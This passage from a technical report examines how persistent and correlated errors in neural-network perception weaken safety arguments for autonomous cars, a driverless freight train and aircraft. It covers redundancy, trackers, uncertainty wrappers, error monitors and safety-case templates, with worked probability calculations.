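Giving each network different input helped more. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five fixed angles and gave each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. They call these views toy sensors, but the views also resemble what a car sees of an object from five positions. The average correlation between networks was 0.24. The best single network was right 82% of the time, and all five together were right 89% of the time. On letters, where all five networks saw the same image, combining their answers improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a single network.

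The toy sensors were still far from independent. If they had been independent, their individual accuracies imply that all five would have been wrong on about 0.09% of digits, but they were all wrong on about 3%. At its strongest setting, the penalty for shared errors lowered the correlation to 0.15, but four of the five networks were then right less than 40% of the time.

These correlations would be too high for redundancy to solve the testing problem. If two systems each fail with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both fail together with a probability of about

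$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2$$

For small $p$, the first term dominates unless $\rho$ is about as small as $p$. The table shows how reliable each system must be if both may fail together at most once in 100 million cases.

| Correlation | Each system may fail | Easier than testing one system alone by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
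| 0.15 | 1 in 15 million | 7 |
| 0.71 | 1 in 71 million | 1.4 |

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their lower estimate of 1.5 trillion labelled frames for testing a car's perception. Two perfectly independent systems would reduce this to 52 million frames, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million. Two systems with a correlation of 0.01 would need 37 billion. At the lowest correlation they measured, the number would fall by at most a factor of ten, to 150 billion.

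A developer also has to show that the correlation is low. If each system may fail once in 10,000 cases, the correlation must be below roughly 0.0001. Gottschalk and colleagues found that proving this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so the argument from redundancy saves little testing.

All these figures come from small networks with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%. Errors from a real camera system and a real lidar system could be less correlated, because fog, darkness and black paint affect them differently. The correlation could also change when failures become rare, if those that remain are on objects that every method gets wrong. The experiments don't settle either point, but they show that separate training, or a separate view, is not enough to assume independence.

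### Trackers that expect errors to last

A better tracker can draw better conclusions from a run of misses, although, unlike a new sensor, it adds no new evidence. In the example from Motro and Ghosh at the start of this report, three misses cut a car's probability of existence from 0.999 to 0.11. The car was real, but it was far ahead and probably had dark paint that absorbed some of the laser light. The detector found it again after three sweeps.

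Motro and Ghosh give every tracked object a hidden property, which is either "detectable" or "not detectable". While an object isn't detectable, the detector has no chance of finding it. The property changes over time as a two-state Markov chain. A detection proves that the object is detectable, while a miss makes this less likely. If $D$ is the probability that an existing object is detectable before a frame, and the detector finds detectable objects with probability $d$, then after a miss it is

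$$P(\text{detectable} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{D(1-d)}{1-Dd}$$

For example, suppose an object is 95% likely to be detectable and the detector finds 90% of detectable objects. One miss lowers the probability that the object is detectable from 95% to 66%. If whether it is detectable doesn't change before the next frame, the chance of another miss rises from 14.5% to about 41%, so a second miss is weaker evidence than the first that the object has gone.

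In their example, objects are detectable 95% of the time, and any departure from this average halves with every sweep. A detectable car therefore becomes undetectable with a probability of 0.025 per sweep, and an undetectable one recovers with a probability of 0.475. Assuming that the detector finds every detectable car, three misses in a row have a probability of

$$0.025 \times 0.525 \times 0.525 \approx 0.0069$$

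This is about 1 in 145, compared with 1 in 8,000 for independent misses. The tracker has to weigh it against the 1 in 1,000 chance that there was no car to begin with, so the car remains the better explanation. The probability of existence falls only to about 0.87, which agrees with the published value of 0.875. The same calculation gives the probability after shorter and longer runs:

| Misses in a row | Existence, independent misses | Existence, persistent misses |
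|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.07 |

After one miss, the persistent model gives the lower probability because its miss rate for a steadily detected car is 2.5% instead of 5%. The lower miss rate also makes the tracker more likely to match a detection in an unexpected place to the existing car and estimate that the car has swerved.

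The settings need to match the detector. The example's settings imply miss runs of about two sweeps on average. On the Lyft recordings described earlier, where mean miss durations ranged up to 50 frames, the tracker would drop many vehicles long before they reappeared. If engineers make it wait longer, it will also keep reporting vehicles that have turned off the road.

Motro and Ghosh treat false alarms in a similar way. Their tracker follows false objects along with real ones, rather than treating each false alarm as an isolated event, and estimates the probability that each object is genuine. It bases this estimate on the detector's confidence score and on the assumptions that false objects rarely move and tend to disappear when the viewing angle changes. In one scene, the detector gave a real car low scores, but the tracker soon found that the car was moving at more than 6 metres per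 second and raised the probability that it was genuine.

They tested both changes on ten KITTI scenes with three detectors. The score is MOTA, which starts at 100 and loses points for misses, false alarms and confused identities.

| Detector | Both changes | Without persistent misses | Without persistent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lidar network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| Simple lidar detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
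| Camera with sparse lidar | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Allowing for persistent false alarms added 5 to 14 points, while allowing for persistent misses added at most about one point. With only ten scenes, a difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The large gains are more convincing because they appeared with all three detectors.

False alarms and misses are partly linked. A tracker that can recognise false objects can accept detections with lower confidence scores, and some of those are real vehicles it would otherwise have missed. Modelling false alarms may therefore have removed some of the misses that the "detectable" state was meant to handle.

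The last row also shows that adding a second sensor can lower the tracker's score. With the camera alone, the tracker scored 42.6. Adding 6 of the lidar's 64 laser beams raised the score to 46.5 when the tracker allowed for persistent false alarms, but lowered it to 33.4 when it didn't. The sparse lidar repeatedly picked up objects that weren't vehicles, and the tracker matched them to vehicles that the camera had detected.

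Motro and Ghosh state that a tracker can't "fix" misses. It can only handle an object sensibly while the detector is missing it. It can't track the pedestrian behind the van until the detector has found them once. Motro and Ghosh's tracker also keeps a map, divided into squares three metres wide, of where undetected vehicles might be. A planner could use a similar map to slow down near the van, which would make the miss less dangerous but wouldn't help the detector find the pedestrian any sooner.

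The trackers that Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados compared in 2026 still had difficulty bridging gaps. But the best tracker did far better than most of the others with the same detections, so the choice of tracker matters a good deal for people the detector has already found.

### Confidence estimates for a series of frames

A car can also act on how likely its current conclusion is to be wrong, for instance by slowing down when it is unsure about a speed limit. After several frames, it needs a single error probability for the combined result. If errors were independent, it could multiply the error probabilities of the frames.

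Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared this method with several others in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that estimates how likely a network's output is to be wrong without looking inside the network. It uses a decision tree to sort images by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, then checks how often the network failed on calibration data under similar conditions. To be cautious, it reports an upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

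The new version also remembers earlier frames of the same traffic sign. It combines the labels by majority vote, with the latest label deciding ties, and adds four facts about the series to the decision tree:

- the share of frames that agree with the vote
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different labels
- the total certainty of the frames that agree

Groß and colleagues tested it on photographs of German traffic signs taken from an approaching car. They used series of ten frames and added realistic rain, haze, glare and other defects, based on weather records and street locations. Most defects stayed the same throughout a series, as they would on a real approach.

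The network mislabelled 7.89% of single images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average over all positions in the series, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. Some of the decline towards the end came from the sign getting larger, which also made single images easier to classify. If errors had been independent, a vote over ten frames with the same average error rate would have been wrong at most about 0.03% of the time, less than a hundredth of the 3.69% observed.

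The table compares ways to estimate the vote's uncertainty. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from estimates below the true error rate. Lower is better for both.

| Estimate for the combined result | Brier score | Overconfidence |
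|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all frames (assumes independence) | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate of any frame | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest estimate of any frame | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with series information | 0.0356 | 0 |

Assuming independence made the estimates about 140 times as overconfident as using the latest frame alone, yet gave a slightly better Brier score. An engineer who compared only overall scores might therefore choose the most dangerous method in the table. Taking the highest estimate was safe but often much too cautious, which could make a car slow down unnecessarily.

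The wrapper did best on both measures. It could give an error limit of 0.72% in 65.9% of cases. Two of its four extra facts, the share of frames that agree and their total certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

A limit of 0.72% is one error in 139, far from what a safety function would need by itself. The 99.9% confidence behind it may also be too high. The calibration images came from 392 original series, each used 28 times with different defects. If the calculation treated all these images as independent, it overstated the amount of evidence, for the same reason as with the million test frames discussed earlier.

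The wrapper also depends on a tracker to recognise when the frames show a new sign, because otherwise votes for the old sign count towards the new one. The wrapper can't assess a sign that the detector missed. And if the network gives the same wrong label in every frame, three of the four extra facts are the same as for a correct series. The only remaining warning is that the network often failed in such conditions during calibration.

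### Flagging frames that disagree

Monitors use the errors that don't persist. If a detector finds a car in one frame and loses it in the next, one of the two results is probably wrong. *Failing to Learn* describes a system that finds such cases without human labels, so it can search everything a test fleet records.

The system checks for missed cars in two ways. The first uses a tracker to follow the image patch of each detected car into the next frame, and records a possible miss if the detector finds nothing there. The second takes the detections from one of two side-by-side cameras, calculates where those cars should appear in the other camera's image, and checks whether the detector found them there too. Many of the possible misses are false alarms, for example because the tracker has drifted off the car. A separate classifier therefore uses the size, position and confidence of each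 possible miss and of overlapping detections to determine whether to flag it.

The researchers trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI. The scores are average precision, where 1 means that the system ranks every real miss above every false alarm.

| Detector | Over time, unfiltered | Over time, filtered | Two cameras, unfiltered | Two cameras, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
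| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

For RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, comparing frames over time flagged 1,335 misses and comparing cameras flagged 1,509, but only 493 misses were flagged by both. RRC therefore made partly different errors on images taken at the same moment, even by cameras mounted close together. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 84.0% to 87.5%.

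A score of 0.94 covers only suspected misses, not all misses, and the system suspects a miss only when two results disagree. If the detector misses a car in every frame from both cameras, the car doesn't enter the calculation, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The score can therefore be high no matter how many misses last for the whole encounter.

Misses at the start of an encounter are a related problem, because the tracker works forwards in time and has nothing to compare until the first detection. In the researchers' example, a car pulls out of a driveway and is detected ten frames later, when a collision may already have happened. Engineers could find these misses in recorded data by playing the video backwards, so that the tracker follows the car from its first detection into the earlier frames. This would help with retraining and with measuring miss runs, but it would not help a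 car that has to brake in real time.

The monitor can also show where errors recur. In recordings from Oxford, some junctions had about twice as many flagged misses per frame as others that looked similar. A development team could use a map of these misses to decide where to test and label more. Human labelers would also find cars there that the detector never found.

To catch a miss that lasts across frames during driving, a monitor needs a signal other than disagreement between frames. *TRIM*, the 2026 monitor described earlier, uses the detector's internal activity instead, but it raised a great many false alarms when it was required to catch nearly all failures.

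## How do safety cases bridge the gap between frames and sequences?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers start with a claim about the whole system, such as a maximum crash rate. They split it into smaller claims until test results or analysis can support each one.

Connecting the top of this argument to the bottom is the hard part for a learned detector. *The missing link* takes two sample claims from an earlier template for autonomous systems: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template had no steps leading from the second claim to the first. To fill them in, an engineer has to know which series of wrong images would cause a crash and how often the detector produces such a series.

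### From a crash to a single frame

The researchers, from the University of Waterloo and the car parts maker DENSO, propose a template of their own for this part of the argument. It has five steps:

1. List the driving situations in which wrong perception could cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic.
2. For each situation, work out which series of errors would make the car do something dangerous. The situation and the series together form a hazardous misperception pattern.
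3. Describe the series in terms of errors in single frames, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres.
4. Divide the situation by conditions that affect perception but not the driving itself, such as rain, darkness or crowds.
5. Measure how often the detector makes the single-frame error under each condition, and calculate from this how often the whole series occurs. The formula for this calculation is the linking expression.

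For each situation, the probability of a crash is then a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{series} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{series, situation})$$

This resembles the hourly-rate formula given earlier, with an extra term for whether a crash follows. The middle term is an average over the conditions $c_j$ from step 4:

$$P(\text{series} \mid \text{situation}) = \sum_j P(c_j \mid \text{situation}) \times F_j(p_j)$$

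Here $p_j$ is the single-frame error rate under condition $c_j$, and $F_j$ is the linking expression for that condition. Engineers use an upper limit for every term, so the result is an upper limit on the crash probability.

They also need an allowance for situations that nobody listed. The researchers suggest using a US government list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could be the basis for the allowance, if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

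Most of this work requires physics, traffic statistics and simulation. Error persistence affects only the linking expression, but a mistake there can outweigh all the others.

### The left turn, with and without independence

In the left-turn example, a car waits to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. If the detector puts that vehicle in the wrong place for several frames, the car may misjudge the vehicle's speed and turn in front of it. The researchers treat position errors caused by rain as independent. But if the oncoming vehicle's surface reflects the sensor's signal badly, the problem recurs in every frame, so the errors are not independent. The two conditions therefore need different linking expressions.

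The researchers give no numbers for this example, so suppose that five wrong positions in a row lead to a dangerous turn, and that the detector gets 10% of positions wrong under either condition. If errors are independent, the linking expression is

$$F(p) = p^5 = 0.00001$$

If an error in the first frame always repeats in the other four, it is

$$F(p) = p \times 1^4 = 0.1$$

Between these extremes, a detector that recovers with probability 0.2 in each frame gives $p(1-r)^4$, or 0.041.

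Now suppose that 20% of left turns happen in rain and 1% happen in front of a badly reflecting vehicle, never both at once:

| Condition | Share of turns | Wrong positions per frame | Five in a row | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Badly reflecting vehicle | 1% | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Neither | 79% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 13 billion |

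The rarest condition accounts for almost all of the total of about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who assumed independent errors throughout would get about 1 in 480,000, nearly 500 times too low.

Errors may not be independent even when every frame is recorded in rain. As with day and night, sorting by condition solves only part of the problem, because rain can be light or heavy. Sorting rain by intensity would help, but a drop of water that stays on the lens could still cause errors in successive frames.

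### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

A second example uses real test images from KITTI. A car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car and has to brake. Its detector is PointPillars, the lidar network described earlier. Braking comfortably takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at 10 frames a second.

The car's tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that in the worst case the car could crash if it then stopped braking for 0.48 seconds, which they rounded up to five frames. They added these to the nine misses to set the limit at 14. To be cautious, they assumed that any 14 misses in the 55 frames, consecutive or not, would lead to a crash.

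For the linking expression, they assumed that misses are independent:

$$F(p) = \sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k} p^k (1-p)^{55-k}$$

They measured $p$ separately for crowded scenes, meaning those with more than ten objects within 40 metres:

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used for $p$ | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| At least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

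Weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, the upper limit is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector's miss rate was slightly lower in them. Their sample was small, with three misses in 67 frames, which leaves a wide margin of error that the linking expression magnifies. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the upper limit for crowded scenes would have been below that for uncrowded ones.

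The published result is that a randomly chosen frame has a probability of at most $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ of being a crash. The researchers assumed one stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at this speed, so the limit works out at one crash in about 125 hours. Several of their assumptions were deliberately cautious, and the true rate could be much lower if misses were independent.

If they aren't, the limit no longer holds. The next table keeps the miss rate at 6.7% and changes only the linking expression.

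| Assumption | At least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 87,000 |
| 1 car in 1,000 never found, other misses independent | 1 in 990 |
| Misses in runs, $r = 0.2$ | More than 1 in 30 |
| A car missed once is missed throughout | 1 in 15 |

The researchers acknowledge this problem in their conclusion. They consider it appropriate to assume independence for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames. They suggest separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars.

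This would be an improvement, but the engineer would also need to know how common unusual cars are. The example used 1,546 frames, but to show with 95% confidence that unusual cars are rarer than 1 in 87,000, a team would have to test the detector on about 260,000 different cars and find none that it misses in every frame.

The count of 14 misses also depends on the tracker. Some trackers need three new detections before they report a car again. With such a tracker, braking would be delayed by two more frames, so 12 misses would be enough. If misses are independent, this change alone makes the dangerous series about 20 times as likely in uncrowded scenes.

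According to the researchers, one advantage of the template is that a team can replace the detector and update only the single-frame error rates in the argument. This works only if the new detector's errors persist in the same way as the old one's. If they last longer, the linking expression changes too, even if the new detector has a lower miss rate.

The template also covers only hazards that occur as separate events, such as approaching a stopped car. The researchers left continuous situations, such as following a truck for an hour, for future work.

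### Limits on misses in consecutive frames

A developer can also skip the linking expression and set a requirement directly for a series of frames. Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, started from the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is on it. From this they derived requirements for the detector, such as placing pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

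Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system introduced at the start of this report. For pedestrians within 80 metres of the car, they require the detector to miss at most one image in 99% of series of five consecutive images, taken at 10 frames a second. They give no separate reason for choosing five images, one miss or 99%.

This requirement is stricter than the single-frame limit, which allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in 4.2% of series. To keep such series within 1%, the miss rate could be at most 3.3% if misses were independent, but at most 1% if every miss lasted for the whole series, so the requirement does penalise persistence.

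But the requirement places no limit on how long a miss may last. A detector that missed one pedestrian in 100 in every frame and found the others in every frame would meet it, because 99% of its series would be perfect. At 20 encounters an hour, that detector would miss a pedestrian entirely every five hours. A requirement that counted encounters would exclude it, but counting half-second windows doesn't distinguish a hundred brief lapses from one pedestrian who is never detected.

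### What the tests of SMIRK found

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK on images from a driving simulator, first during development and then in an independent test with new pedestrian figures. They tested the detector alone and with a filter that rejects images unlike those in the training data. In the independent test, the detector alone produced false alarms on 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%, so it needed the filter, which reduced the rate to 0.015%.

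However, their test tables allow two or more misses in 3% of series, whereas the written requirement allows this in only 1%.

| Test | Series with two or more misses | Written limit (1%) | Limit in the test tables (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, detector alone | 0.21% | Met | Met |
| Development, with filter | 0.24% | Met | Met |
| Independent, detector alone | 0.13% | Met | Met |
| Independent, with filter | 2.3% | Not met | Met |

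SMIRK runs with the filter, and in that configuration it fails this requirement as originally written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements.

The same results show how strongly the errors persisted. In the independent test, the detector alone missed 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about three series would have contained two or more of them, but 201 did.

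The likely reason is that the misses happened as pedestrians entered or left the picture. The pedestrian touched the edge in 1,031 images, and the detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of these. It also missed exactly 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. Away from the edge, its miss rate was therefore only about 0.03%. The average miss rate was 0.14%, but it was 16% at the edge of the picture, where a pedestrian stepping out from the roadside first appears.

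The filter's errors were even more concentrated. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 92% of them involved one of the test's three pedestrian figures, a male construction worker. Perhaps the filter rejected him because his clothes were too unlike those in the training data, which included no construction workers. For the woman in the test, the filter added only 13 misses. With only three figures, the test can't show how many other kinds of pedestrian the filter would reject.

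In operation, the filter also follows a rule of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames contain. This prevents the filter from accepting a traffic cone that it has already rejected. But if it wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first frame, no later frame can correct the mistake.

The hazard analysis partly explains why Borg and colleagues accepted this. They judged that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do almost nothing when the car brakes hard for no reason. That argument doesn't apply to a car without a driver.

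They also ran the complete system through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time and avoided a collision in 23 cases. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Since SMIRK never missed a pedestrian, these tests don't show what happens during a run of misses. If the 25 encounters were a random sample, the system could still fail to recognise the pedestrian in 11% of encounters.

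### Several cameras instead of several frames

A safety case can also rely on several detectors instead of repeated frames. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated the risk for a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. Their target is at most one missed obstacle in ten million hours. Such a train has to take over obstacle detection from the driver, and Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, discuss the same problem for a regional train.

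Their design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, each with its own camera and processor. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so it can hit an obstacle without first receiving a warning only if all six channels miss the obstacle or the voting fails.

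From published results, the researchers concluded that current image recognition fails in at least 2% of cases. For their example they assumed 4% for each channel, with an obstacle or badly degraded images occurring twice a day. If the channels fail independently, both channels of a module fail together with probability $0.04^2$, or 0.0016. For all three modules,

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

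which is about 300 times better than the target. (The paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour for a single module, but its own figures multiply to $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. The error doesn't affect the final result.)

This is the argument from repeated frames with six channels instead of ten frames, since $0.0016^3$ is $0.04^6$. It has the same weakness:

| Assumption | Missed obstacles per hour | Mean time between them |
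|---|---|---|
| One channel | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 300 hours |
| One module, independent channels | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 7,500 hours |
| Three modules, all channels independent | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2.9 billion hours |
| The same, but no channel can find 1 obstacle in 10,000 | $8.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 120,000 hours |
| Target | $10^{-7}$ | 10 million hours |

The system meets the target only if fewer than 1 in 830,000 obstacles are missed by all six channels. By the rule of three, showing this directly would mean testing about 2.5 million different obstacles without all six channels missing the same one.

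Gleirscher and colleagues propose a less direct test. For each test image, software would identify the pixels that determined each channel's result. A chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two quantities are related, would then compare the two sets. If they were unrelated, the researchers would conclude that the channels fail independently; otherwise, developers would retrain the network or change its structure. The paper reports no results from such a test.

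This test may not work, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and those pixels change position with the obstacle. The two sets of pixels would therefore be related, and channels that work well would fail the test. Two channels might also use different pixels and still both miss a dark object at night. Comparing the failures themselves would be more convincing. If both channels fail in 4% of cases, 10,000 obstacles should produce about 16 joint failures if the channels are independent, and a much higher number would suggest that they are not. This approach is impractical for all six channels, which, if independent, should fail together only once in 244 million obstacles.

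The researchers make some allowance for shared causes. Fog or snow can blind all the cameras at once, so they expect the sensors to detect when successive images show no discernible shapes, and the train then stops. They exclude such weather from the independence claim.

Their calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent over time. It gives each channel one chance to recognise an obstacle, although a real train would film the obstacle many times as it approached. This is cautious, since extra frames can't make a complete miss more likely. The result therefore doesn't depend on how long misses last, provided the 4% applies at a distance from which the train can still stop. Its main assumption is that the channels fail independently of each other.

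The analysis covers only missed obstacles, but the voting rule also makes false alarms more common. If each of the six channels produced one false alarm every ten hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 100 minutes.

### What a tracking filter needs from its detector

In aviation, EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) approaches the problem from the tracker's side, treating the neural network as a sensor whose noisy measurements conventional software then filters. The team did the work in 2020 and 2021 and published the current version in 2024.

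Conventional filters rest on assumptions about a sensor's errors, and the report lists those that a neural network would have to meet:

- The errors average zero, so the network doesn't err systematically in one direction.
- Their covariances are known, meaning how large the errors typically are and how errors in different outputs relate to each other.
- Errors at different times are uncorrelated.
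- The errors are also uncorrelated with the filter's starting estimate and with random changes in the movement it is tracking.

Tests of a neural network usually show only that its average error over all conditions is small. The average can be small even if the network always errs in the same direction in one kind of scene. In such cases, Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data or, if that isn't possible, identifying the conditions in which systematic errors occur and dealing with them another way.

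Suppose a filter averages ten measurements of another aircraft's position, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1 metre. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.91 metres. A filter that assumes uncorrelated errors still reports 0.32 metres, so the avoidance software relies on a position whose standard deviation is almost three times the reported value.

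The report doesn't strictly require independence. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking movement, is still the best linear method if errors are uncorrelated but not independent. Uncorrelated errors are enough for estimating a position, but not for calculating the probability of a run of misses. Suppose frames 1 and 2 each fail half the time, independently, and frame 3 fails exactly when the first two have the same result. Any two of these frames are uncorrelated, but all three fail a quarter of the time, instead of an eighth as they would if all three were independent.

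Cima and colleagues want developers to reduce, as far as possible, the series of errors caused by scarce training data. Developers also need methods to show that no significant errors of this kind remain, such as calculating the average error separately for different operating conditions. The report doesn't limit how correlated the errors may be or how long a series may last. Checking averages by condition would reveal a detector that is weak at dusk, but not one that alternates between long good and bad spells under the same conditions.

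The report also suggests treating successive images as repeated measurements to estimate how uncertain the network is. This works for errors that change from frame to frame, but when an error persists, the measurements agree and the network appears certain. The report mentions a case in which the network consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters.

Chapter 6 of the report applies these ideas to a system that detects other aircraft, but the public version omits the analysis of how the tracker and the network work together. It does include the hazard ratings. A failure without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course is rated "hazardous" if the system only advises a pilot and "catastrophic" if the aircraft flies itself. An argument about errors over time therefore has to be much stronger for the autonomous aircraft, even with the same camera and network.

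### What standards leave to the developer

None of these safety cases takes its limit on a series of errors from a standard. Borg and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier research, *The missing link* calculated its limit from braking distances, and Gleirscher and colleagues didn't need a limit.

ISO 21448 is the main standard on this subject for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or perception isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to identify such situations, test the system in them and improve it where necessary. According to Borg and colleagues, the standard leaves developers to gather the evidence for this themselves. For Borg's team, that included deciding how many misses in a row to allow and how to test for them.

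ISO/PAS 8800 addresses nearly identical frames in training and test data. Borg and colleagues similarly kept all frames from a video together when they divided their data for training and validation. Keeping the frames together makes test results more trustworthy, but it doesn't limit how long the detector may miss a pedestrian.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A network can fail to recognise a fallen tree without any hardware fault, so the standard would not accept their multiplication of failure probabilities. They propose certifying the system under ANSI/UL 4600 instead, a standard for autonomous products that lets developers include a trained network's remaining errors in their analysis. ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical targets for different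 levels of safety, so Gleirscher and colleagues took their target of one failure in ten million hours from earlier research on railways.

In aviation, the joint report by EASA and Daedalean contains the most explicit conditions on errors over time, but it isn't binding and, under its disclaimer, it creates no expectations about future certification. EASA opened its first guidance on machine learning for consultation in April 2021. The guidance sets objectives for systems that assist a human, and EASA planned to base later rules on it.
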